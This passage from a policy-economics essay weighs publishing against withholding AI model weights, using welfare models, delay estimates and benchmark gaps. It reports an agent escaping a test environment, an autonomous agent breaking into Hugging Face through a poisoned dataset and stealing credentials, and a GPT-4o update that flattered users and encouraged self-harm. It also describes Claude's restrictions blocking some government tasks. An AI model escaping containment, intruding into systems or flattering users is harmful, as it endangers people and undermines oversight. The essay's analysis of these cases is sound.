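Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, endorsed a limit of this kind on 30 November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they describe human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to restrict how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future. They reject that surrender altogether, rather than specifying how many cured diseases would justify it, and want every leading lab to do the same.

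The practical proposals are less strict. Labs would agree on capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. The thresholds could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but Altman and Brockman do not say where it should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. The education writer Downes (2026) calls the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future*.

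That criticism goes a little too far. A lab can treat a loss as unacceptable and still revise its view of which models risk causing it, just as a wildlife agency might allow more hunting after a herd recovers. By OpenAI's account, an agent escaped a closed test environment in September, and the company responded by pausing work on its strongest models, both training and testing, at a real cost to its competitive position. But a threshold the labs can agree among themselves to loosen offers little of the protection of precommitment. Until they name a first threshold and someone to enforce it, the statement shows OpenAI's highest priority but doesn't specify which models it may build.

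The statement is about building superintelligence, not publishing weights. A lab that applied the same priority to publication would ask whether people could stay in control of a model once anyone could copy and alter it. They obviously could with a small image generator. But if people can keep a model in check only by monitoring it and being able to shut it down, publishing its weights would remove the safeguard the lab relies on.

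### Choosing the threshold

A limit of zero would forbid nearly everything, because almost any policy carries some chance of disaster. Hosting a model, for instance, carries the risk that thieves will steal its weights. Bishop and Scott would prefer to avoid probabilities because people deciding about extinction may not know all the possible outcomes, a condition they call "nescience". But they acknowledge in a footnote that no species is certain to survive, and that meeting the standard in practice means making survival very probable. Someone therefore still has to decide how high that probability must be.

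The threshold also has to account for the combined risk of many releases. If each release may carry a 1 in 1,000 chance of mass death, and labs publish 100 models that all just meet the threshold, the chance of at least one disaster is about 9.5 per cent. A regulator who wanted to keep the total at 1 in 1,000 would have to divide that allowance among the labs, which would compete for shares of it.

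A record of harmless releases helps even less here than in setting a one-time charge, because it would take about 3,000 harmless releases to confidently rule out a risk of 1 in 1,000. In practice, a lab has to use a substitute, such as a capability threshold, and ask whether a model can give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Testers can answer that question, but converting their result into a probability of mass death still requires judgement.

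A limit also implies a price. Rejecting the release in the first example gives up 60 units to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, which an expected-value calculation supports only if the disaster is worse than 60,000 units. Defenders of limits can accept this, because someone may be confident that the deaths of millions are worse than a loss of 60,000 units without being able to say whether they are as bad as losing a million or a billion. The implied price becomes a problem if the limit is absolute, because it rises with the benefits given up. If the release were worth 18,000 units, the implied price would be almost 18 million, and at some point even a cautious person would want to reconsider. The exception for unacceptable costs lets them do so.

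### When limits conflict

Withholding a model can also carry grave risks, for instance if defenders need it to detect a new pathogen. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that when every option carries such risks, a strong ban on risky actions "leads in no direction at all", because it forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between.

American courts have faced this conflict. Some appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, and they readily issued injunctions against projects that might cause it. As Sunstein explains in his essay on irreversible harm, they made an exception when the injunction itself would do irreparable harm. For example, blocking a logging road could stop crews from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through national forests. The Supreme Court rejected the presumption in 1987 and told judges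 to weigh the harms on both sides, though it expected the balance to usually favour protecting the environment where damage was likely.

Suppose publishing a model's weights carries a 0.3 per cent chance of mass death, withholding the model carries a 0.2 per cent chance, and the limit is 0.1 per cent. Both policies exceed the limit, but the lab has to do something. It should first look for another policy, such as giving vetted defenders hosted access, that might bring both risks below the limit. If it finds none and the two disasters would be equally bad, it can choose the lower probability and withhold the model. But if one policy risks mass death and the other a permanent loss of human control, the lab has to judge how much worse one disaster would be than the other, and the limit was supposed to make that kind of comparison unnecessary.

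## The case that withholding also destroys options

A lab that withholds a model can still publish it later, but other people may suffer permanent losses in the meantime. Attackers may do lasting damage that defenders could have prevented with the model, and customers who come to depend on a few providers may find it hard to leave. If so, an analysis that counts irreversible losses only from open weights is biased towards withholding.

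### Harm that later access cannot undo

Suppose a lab withholds an AI model that a clinic would have used to find a security flaw before thieves did. In January, the thieves use the flaw to steal the clinic's patient records and publish them. If the lab releases the model in June, the clinic can prevent the next break-in, but the records stay public.

Losses like this can change the answer in the earlier two-period example, where releasing the weights now was worth 14 units and waiting to learn more was worth 16. Suppose waiting also allows 5 units of damage in period one that defenders with the model would have prevented. Waiting is then worth 11, so the lab should release the weights now, even though it would still learn as much from waiting as before.

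The 5 units are an ordinary loss from waiting, and once the analyst has counted them in full, their permanence is no reason to add more. The size of the losses from withholding depends mainly on which groups it leaves without the model and for how long.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey measures each group's access in discounted years, which are years of having the capability, weighted by the discount factor. Suppose that a group has a constant chance λ per year of finding an adequate substitute while the lab withholds the model. A group that finds one after T years has the capability from then on, which is worth e^(−ρT)/ρ discounted years. Averaging over all possible values of T gives the group's expected access:

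A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

This expression increases with λ. Withholding therefore gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted access than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster. The discount rate affects the size of the gap but not which group has more access.

In the baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, and the discount rate is 0.35. With the weights withheld, adversaries get 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders get 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90, a gap of about 0.18. Immediate release would give both groups 1/0.35 = 2.86. Withholding therefore reduces adversaries' access by 0.77 discounted years and defenders' access by 0.95.

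The result is about access and doesn't settle which policy is better. Opportunistic adversaries rarely find substitutes, so they gain almost the full benefit of a release. Commey scanned 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was the best policy in 2.5 per cent of the combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2 per cent of those in the highest quarter.

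Release can also help sophisticated adversaries more than defenders. After t years, it has raised a group's expected capability by q·e^(−λt), where q is the model's usefulness to the group, λ is the yearly rate at which the group finds substitutes, and e^(−λt) is the chance that it would still have none. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the model is equally useful to both sides (q = 1), but defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at only 0.2. After one year, release has added 0.819 to the adversaries' expected capability and 0.223 to the defenders', because most defenders would have had a substitute by then anyway.

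Adversaries can gain more than defenders from release even if they find substitutes faster. Suppose adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year and defenders at 0.5, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After one year, release adds 0.677 to the adversaries' capability and 0.607 to the defenders'. An analyst therefore needs to know both what each side can do with the model and how soon each side could get a substitute.

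The case for release is much stronger when the main adversary already has a substitute. Withholding then takes nothing from that adversary, and only opportunistic misuse and the one-time charge count against release. At Commey's baseline values, safeguarded release is then better than controlled access if it lets defenders prevent more than 0.084 units of harm a year. Commey's harm function implies that they would prevent the equivalent of about 0.38 a year.

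Nobody has measured these rates. A lab that justifies withholding by saying it gives defenders time is making an assumption about the rates, as is a critic who says it mostly hurts defenders.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign that it had altered public models.

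Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading models hosted by commercial providers. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked them because they could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no attacker data or credentials left the company's systems.

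The case shows that controlled access can fail a legitimate defender during an emergency. It also shows that defenders depend on earlier releases for substitutes, since Hugging Face could switch models quickly only because someone had already published a capable one.

One case can't show how often providers refuse such requests, how long it would take to get an exception, or whether Hugging Face could have managed without GLM-5.2. Commey notes that answering these questions would take matched trials of incident response, which nobody reported. The providers are also unnamed. The case doesn't show that refusals lead to permanent harm either, because Hugging Face found another model and reported no damage from the delay.

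The case is also poor evidence for publishing the most capable models. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it was testing with reduced safeguards. The public could not use that model, and an older open-weight model was good enough to analyse the attack. Commey warns against concluding either that ordinary hosted access caused the intrusion or that publishing weights would have prevented it.

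Some remedies do not require publishing a model's weights. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that Diana Kelley, a security executive at Noma Security, saw the problem as the lack of a verified route for incident responders, not the safeguards themselves. Hugging Face itself said its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Commey suggests that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode, or that responders could keep a vetted model on their own machines without anyone publishing its weights.

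### A one-time cost for controlled access

Commey's welfare formula subtracts a term, I_C, for permanent losses under controlled access. It covers provider compromise, such as intruders taking over the provider's systems; political capture, in which a government or faction gains control of the provider; and correlated failure, in which one fault cuts off everyone who relies on the same service.

The baseline sets I_C to zero, but the main scan varies it from 0 to 0.65. Controlled access was the best policy at 25.8 per cent of the points in the lowest quarter of that range and at 12.7 per cent in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by adversaries reduced the share by about as much, from 25.3 to 12.9 per cent across its own range. As with the other scans, these shares depend on ranges that Commey chose without data.

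Even a small penalty for the risks of controlled access, I_C, can change the baseline advice to wait before publishing. A lab that gives selected defenders early access runs those risks until it publishes the weights, so the model applies a larger share of I_C the longer the lab waits. Whether waiting is better than immediate safeguarded release then depends only on how far the penalty on safeguarded weights exceeds I_C, and waiting is better if the gap is at least about 0.27. If the penalty on safeguarded weights is 0.38, immediate safeguarded release becomes the best policy once I_C exceeds about 0.11. If I_C exceeds about 0.50, controlled access ranks last, behind even minimally restricted release.

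The test for counting a loss against open weights should also apply, in reverse, to withholding them. A loss belongs in I_C only if publishing the weights would have prevented it and the rest of the analysis leaves it out. An afternoon's service outage is a temporary loss of benefits, so it belongs in the yearly flow. Theft of the weights counts only in part, because publishing them would also give them to the thieves. The part that counts is the loss that arises because attackers may have the model while most defenders do not.

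Political capture is a better candidate, because whoever captures a dominant provider may be able to use it to stay in control. But Commey admits that surveillance, censorship and sudden withdrawal can enter either the benefit flow or I_C and are not observed separately, so an analyst could easily count them twice.

### Dependence on a few providers

Dependence may last longer than the restriction that caused it. A hospital that builds its records system around one hosted model trains its staff and adapts its software to work with that model. If the weights of an equally good model become public five years later, the hospital can download them, but it must still pay to switch and find people who can run the new model.

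*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) argues that restricting open weights without a supervised alternative makes most countries more dependent on foreign providers and pushes some users towards services that nobody oversees. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of them offer the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. The United States has about three quarters of the world's measured AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. Most other countries cannot train a leading model, so they must download someone else's or send their data to a foreign provider. Tse and colleagues also credit open weights with spreading the capacity to govern AI beyond a few countries and labs, though one of the organisations behind their framework publishes such models.

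Gomes has better evidence that dependence exists than that restricting weights drives people to covert use. In one survey that Gomes cites, 69 per cent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools that their employer had banned. Those employees were evading a workplace rule, mostly through hosted services, so the survey is weak evidence of what a government would do if a lab withheld a model. Gomes also cites the smuggling of at least $160 million worth of advanced chips, which shows that determined buyers get around hardware controls. But weights are much easier to copy than chips, and much harder to replace if nobody publishes them.

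The evidence doesn't show that dependence is irreversible either. Models are getting cheaper to run, and customers can often change providers. Gomes replies that cheap hosted models would still leave countries relying on foreign platforms. This is plausible, but an analyst would need to know how much switching costs and whether that cost grows over time. Without those numbers, dependence counts as a continuing loss of uncertain length.

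Gomes accepts that copies that give a country independence also let anyone remove a model's safeguards. The proposed solution is to build controls into chips, which could perform less well if they did not check in with an authority. These chips would restore some power over copied weights but create a new dependence on whoever sets the rules. Older chips would keep working without the controls for years.

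### The power to withdraw as a risk

A welfare analysis usually counts a provider's ability to withdraw a model as an advantage, but customers who rely on the model may see it as a threat. The US government took that position in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026). The memorandum directs national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. It cites "dangerous dependencies on single vendors" and requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows waivers of up to a year. Fudan University reports that an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, linked the clause to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company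 that makes the Claude models.

That dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance. The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, then excluded Claude from its supply chain. At oral argument, the government accused the company of demanding "an operational veto" on lawful uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) describes the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, and that the government could buy something else.

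The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* on 25 September 2026. The majority noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. A disagreement over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had also left the department unsure that the model would work when needed.

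The judges disagreed about whether such a risk requires bad intent. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, the majority looked at what Anthropic does and disregarded its reasons. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought that Congress had aimed the law at hostile actors who use deception. A federal judge in California had found in August that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing in October, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely.

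A legal finding of risk does not show whether a provider's power is good for society. Someone who thinks domestic surveillance with AI would do great harm could count Anthropic's restrictions as a benefit, while the Pentagon counts them as a drawback. Neither the memorandum nor the ruling calls for publishing weights. A government can protect itself with a contract or with a private copy on its own machines. Either removes the provider's power over that government without changing anyone else's access.

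The usual case for recall assumes that the provider would withdraw a model only when withdrawal was good for people. In the earlier example of a hosted service, the power to close a harmful service after five years was worth 46.7 units, because it gave a 20 per cent chance of saving 233.6. There is an 80 per cent chance that the model turns out well, and closing the service permanently would then lose the same 233.6 units. If the provider had a 25 per cent chance of closing it anyway, because of political pressure or a change of owner, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.25 × 233.6 = 46.7, which cancels the value of recall. At any higher chance, people would be better off if nobody could close the service.

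The 25 per cent figure is based on the assumption that customers have no other model to turn to. If they can switch to a rival provider or an older open-weight model, they lose much less from a bad withdrawal, but a good withdrawal also prevents less harm because attackers can switch too.

### Opposing irreversibilities

Environmental economists have studied policy choices where both acting and waiting can cause permanent losses. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, consider Asian carp, invasive fish that spread north through the Mississippi and could reach the Great Lakes. Once established there, the fish would be practically impossible to eradicate, which is a reason to act early. But the measures against them have large sunk costs, money that can't be recovered if the measures prove unnecessary, which is a reason to wait until the threat is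 clearer.

Sims and Finnoff compare an environmental threshold, where the damage becomes irreversible, with an economic threshold, where it becomes worth paying the sunk cost. If the economic threshold comes first, the government acts in time. Otherwise, the damage becomes permanent before action looks worthwhile. In *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, Sims adds that political inflexibility may also make a policy hard to reverse, and writes that the economic effect is often larger than the environmental one.

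That finding does not apply directly to model weights. A carp barrier costs a great deal at the start, whereas a lab can decline to publish a file at almost no initial cost. Carp also keep spreading while the government waits, but waiting brings a lab no closer to publication unless someone steals the weights. The loss from withholding is mainly a flow, the use that people miss each year.

Sunk costs matter more when a restriction needs institutions. A government might create a licensing agency, pay for secure data centres and persuade companies to build their products around approved providers. If the model later proved harmless, much of that spending would be lost, and the agency and the providers would have reasons to defend the restriction. An analyst should count these costs for a permanent licensing system, but not for a lab that holds back one model for six months.

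### Whether restrictions can be lifted later

The usual reply is that people can lift a restriction but cannot withdraw copied weights, which spread "quickly and irreversibly" according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). No restriction is quite so final, since a legislature can repeal even a badly entrenched law.

The ability to lift a restriction has little value if nobody will use it. Commey points out that controlled access protects a lab's subscription revenue and keeps its users dependent, so the lab may want to keep restricting access after the security reasons are gone. A lab can also have selfish reasons to publish its weights too soon, such as undercutting a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse.

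Lifting a restriction also does nothing for people harmed while it was in force. A lab can reduce that harm without publishing, by giving vetted defenders hosted access or a private copy, and it can later widen or end the hosted access. It has no comparable intermediate option once the weights are public. This is the best argument for treating publishing and withholding differently, but it depends on how many defenders the lab can reach. Commey assumes a relative breadth of 1 for publication, 0.48 for a programme of selected defenders and 0.18 for ordinary controlled access.

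In the two-period example, early access for selected defenders would have to prevent 3 of the 5 units of damage to make waiting as good as immediate release. If it prevented only half the damage, waiting would be worth 13.5 and immediate release 14, so the lab should still publish at once.

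## Whether keeping the option open is worth the wait

In the two-period example, waiting was worth 16 units and immediate release 14. That lead depends on the assumptions that the lab was certain to learn by period two whether the model was dangerous, and that nobody else published an equivalent model before then. In practice, a lab may wait and learn nothing useful, or learn that its model is dangerous only after a competitor has published one just as capable.

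### How the wait can fail

Let p be the probability that decisive evidence arrives by period two, and s the probability that another developer has published an equivalent model by then. If the evidence arrives and nobody else has published, the lab can avoid the bad outcome, so its position is worth 16. If no evidence arrives, the lab falls back on its original estimates and publishes, which is worth 4 on average. If a substitute appears, the lab's choice no longer matters, because people get the gain of 20 or suffer the loss of 60 from the other model. That is also worth 4 on average. Waiting is therefore worth

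4 + 12p(1 − s)

and it beats immediate release only if p(1 − s) is greater than 5/6. A lab that is 90 per cent sure of getting the evidence and 90 per cent sure that no substitute will appear does not meet this condition. Its p(1 − s) is 0.81, waiting is worth 13.7, and it should publish now.

The same formula applies to an imperfect test that never flags a harmless model as dangerous, if p is the probability that the test detects a dangerous one. If the test wrongly flags a share f of harmless models, the value of waiting falls by 16f, because the lab then withholds models that would have done good. With a 95 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous model, a 10 per cent rate of false alarms and no substitutes, waiting is worth 4 + 11.4 − 1.6 = 13.8, still slightly less than immediate release.

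Waiting is justified only if p(1 − s) is high, because it gives up 10 units in period one. If the lab hosted the model in the meantime and users got 7 of those units, waiting would give up only 3, and p(1 − s) would have to exceed only 1/4. A lab with poor evidence and active competitors can therefore still have good reason to wait, if its users lose little in the meantime.

### Evidence that comes with time

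In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence arrives with time. A disaster, if there is going to be one, is equally likely to become apparent whether every sector uses the new technology or none does. Each quiet year therefore makes the planner a little more confident that there won't be one. Acemoglu and Lensman adopt this assumption mostly for simplicity, but they also argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology before it is fully rolled out.

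This kind of learning can be very slow. With a 20 per cent initial probability of disaster and the arrival rate of 0.1 a year from the earlier worked case, one quiet year lowers the probability to 18.4 per cent and five quiet years lower it to 13.2 per cent. If the technology is dangerous, the chance of finding out within a year is only 9.5 per cent. At this rate, a lab would have to wait about 18 years for p to reach 5/6, even if no substitute ever appeared.

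A lab can learn faster by looking for evidence instead of waiting for a disaster. Capability tests are quick, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 within two months of its release. But such tests show what a model can do for a skilled tester, and provide much less evidence about how many people will misuse it or how well defenders will cope. Those facts are often the ones that would change the lab's decision.

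### Evidence that comes from use

The economist Joshua Gans thinks the case for delay depends heavily on where the evidence comes from. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he compares the process in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, which he calls "lab learning", with learning by doing. Under learning by doing, harms come to light only when people use the technology, so a planner who waits learns nothing.

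In Gans's model, a planner chooses how widely to adopt a technology in each of two periods. If the technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of possible uses the planner has allowed. Suppose full adoption brings benefits of 1 unit per period, a harmful technology also does 3 units of damage, and the planner values a unit next period at 0.9 units today. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period.

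| Probability that the technology is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Full | Full | 78% |
| 35% | None | Full | 46% |
| 45% | None | Full | None |

If the planner can reverse adoption, learning by use is a strong reason to adopt quickly. At a 45 per cent probability of harm, full adoption loses 0.35 units on average in the first period, but it reveals whether the technology is harmful. There is a 55 per cent chance that the technology is harmless, in which case its continued use is worth 0.9 units today. That adds 0.495 units on average, more than the expected first-period loss, so the planner should adopt the technology and drop it if it proves harmful.

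Irreversibility affects optimists and pessimists in opposite ways. At 25 per cent, a planner with nothing to learn would adopt the technology fully, but one who can learn would hold back about a fifth because it could not undo earlier adoption. At 35 per cent, a planner with nothing to learn would never adopt, but one who can learn should try the technology on a moderate scale, since a good result would justify full adoption later.

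Publishing weights is all or nothing, however, so a lab cannot limit adoption to 46 per cent. In Gans's model, full and irreversible adoption reveals for certain whether the technology is harmful, but too late for the planner to act on it. Learning by use is therefore a better reason to open a hosted service early than to publish weights early.

Some harms will also not show up in any laboratory test. Gans gives the example of schools, where AI may at first make assessment harder and demotivate students but later offer them personalised teaching. A trial can measure the direct effect on a class, but not what happens once teachers, students and employers have all changed their behaviour. A developer that waits for test results on harms of this kind may wait indefinitely, because only wide use of some model, not necessarily its own, will show whether they occur. Developers who publish earlier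 and weaker models give everyone else some evidence about what people do with weights, though a more capable model may behave differently.

### A cap on the rate of scaling

*Technology Speed Limits* models a firm that can increase the scale of a technology but never reduce it. The firm learns both as the scale grows and as time passes. Some facts take both scale and time to learn, such as a side effect that appears only after many people have used a product for years. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it has worse incentives, because it captures a disproportionate share of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

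The proposed rule is an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out how far it would choose to scale the technology, given what it knows, and forbids the firm to go further. The firm pays nothing if it stays below the cap, and the regulator adjusts later caps as evidence comes in. The paper's first theorem is that no other rule, including a tax, guarantees society a better worst-case outcome across all the ways the firm might learn and all the incentives the model allows.

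The intuition behind the proof is that the firm cares less about harm than society does, so anything that makes the firm cautious should make society cautious too. A firm that wants to go faster than the cap may be ignoring harm to other people, and the cap stops it. A firm that chooses to go slower gives up profits, most likely so that it can still change course if bad news arrives.

Regulators often announce a policy and later prefer another. According to a second theorem, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both offers the best guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it. This addresses one worry about waiting, that whoever imposes a delay may not intend to end it.

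Both theorems assume a single firm, so a cap on the firm is a cap on the technology. Slowing one developer while five others carry on would not limit the technology's scale. Because a lab cannot publish weights gradually, the rule would ban publication until the regulator itself would choose to publish, while allowing hosted use up to a rising cap.

### What staged release can teach

A staged release follows roughly that pattern. The lab first hosts the model and watches how people use it, then decides whether to release the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* recommends this approach because a developer can discover unexpected uses and change its safeguards or release plans while it can still withhold the weights.

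The paper contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model then downloaded more than three million times a month. The GPT-4o case supports learning by use fairly well, because OpenAI had not found the problem serious enough to stop the release.

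A lab learns more from hosted use than from the same amount of use after publication, because a provider can monitor a hosted model but not published copies. So if p depends on use, most of the useful learning has to happen before the weights are public.

A hosted service still reveals little about what people would do with the model after removing its safeguards. A lab can learn some of this by attacking its own model before release. It can also offer fine-tuning as a hosted service and monitor how customers use it, since researchers have already used such services to elicit harmful behaviour from models. Neither method covers techniques that people will invent in the years after the weights are published.

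Time can be valuable even when nobody learns anything about the model, because defenders can use it to repair weaknesses. *Technology Speed Limits* includes this possibility in an extension, where a dangerous technology may become safe over time, and more slowly the larger its scale. Commey works out how likely a defender-first window is to give such a head start. Suppose that the selected defenders finish deploying their protection at a rate of d a year, that sophisticated adversaries find a substitute at a rate of a, and that the lab publishes after τ years. The chance that the defenders finish before both of the other events is

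d/(d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a)τ))

With Commey's baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for adversaries, a six-month window has about a 60 per cent chance of success. Extending it to 1.72 years, the baseline optimum, raises the chance only to 72 per cent. If defenders are slow (d = 0.5) and adversaries fast (a = 4), a one-year window has an 11 per cent chance of success, and no window can exceed one in nine. A lab that proposes waiting to help defenders should know how quickly they can deploy a fix.

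### Anthropic's six weeks

Developers sometimes choose to wait before they have a model to release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, which is how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment and other safety work.

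Security work protects the option, which a theft of the weights would destroy. Alignment work makes the bad outcome less likely, whatever the lab later decides about access.

In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He adds that no security or safety incident caused the delay.

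Anthropic has delayed one training run while continuing its other research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks the delay will gain very little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the group's model it postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

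Restrictions on research itself have larger effects in the same group's estimates. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Lifland estimates that repeating this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15 per cent cap on the computing power used for capabilities research would cause a delay of roughly a year. These estimates all depend on one group's view of how AI speeds up its own development, so they do not confirm one another.

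A delay of 2 to 3 days is disappointing for anyone who wants dangerous AI to arrive later. The wait may still be worthwhile, because it gives Anthropic's staff six weeks to work on security and alignment before the training run starts, but nobody has measured how much protection that work produces.

The economist Li Gan models this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the main scenario, a lab that devotes all its computing power to safety research halves the monthly risk of catastrophe every 2.9 months. To bring the most capable model under the regulator's risk ceiling, the lab must cut the risk by a factor of 57, which takes at least 17.2 months. A rival's progress sets a deadline of 30 months, made up of 18 months of development at full speed and 12 months of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no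 schedule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

At the scenario's rate, six weeks would reduce the monthly risk by about 28 per cent, and only if the lab used all its chips for safety research. Gan took the scenario's values from the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the percentages are illustrative. But the structure is the same as in the two-period example. Research productivity corresponds to p and the rival's deadline to s, and a wait can do well on one but fail on the other.

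### How far behind open-weight models are

The most detailed evidence on substitutes concerns hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and compared their release dates with those of closed models that had performed about as well. The open models trailed by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

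The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with difficulty levels ranging from a technically minded novice to an expert with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February at every level of difficulty, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

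The second was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish without help. One of them required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had not been at the frontier seven months before.

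AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and the networks had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It warns that the results do not show whether open models will soon match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. When those two closed models appeared in April, they brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

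Newer figures are similar. Aspen Digital reports that the AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3 and placed it above GLM-5.2 but well below the most recent closed models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. This does not show that the gap has widened since July, because the index and the AISI's tests measure different things.

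The gap in general ability seems to be somewhat shorter. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates it at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and notes that the gap resets with every release cycle. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's average of about four months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

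### Why the gap is not a waiting time

Commey warns against reading these figures as the time a lab gains by withholding a model, because the gap between two release dates differs from the time a particular actor needs to get a substitute. Both also differ from the time it takes to mount an attack or install a defence.

Some actors will be faster than the gap suggests, because they can steal the weights or buy access through an intermediary. Commey treats these routes as independent, in which case their rates add. If an actor's yearly success rates were 0.2 by theft, 0.5 through intermediaries and 2 through someone else's publication, the combined rate would be 2.7, and the average wait would be about four and a half months. Closing the intermediaries' accounts would lengthen the wait by only about a month.

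Other actors will be slower, because they lack the chips to run a published model or the staff to turn its output into a working repair. Running costs are a smaller obstacle than they were. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These estimates exclude operators' wages and the work of getting into a real target, so an attacker's total costs may have fallen much less.

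The average gap is also of little use to a lab whose model is already at the open frontier, since its closest substitutes are other open models. Suppose the developer of GLM-5.2 had withheld its weights in June. On 27 July, Moonshot published Kimi K3, which did better in the hacking tests. Withholding GLM-5.2 would therefore have delayed access to a model this capable by less than two months for any group able to run one as large as Kimi K3. A closed developer at the frontier may have longer than the average gap if its newest model is an unusually large advance.

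### Adjusting the charge for substitutes

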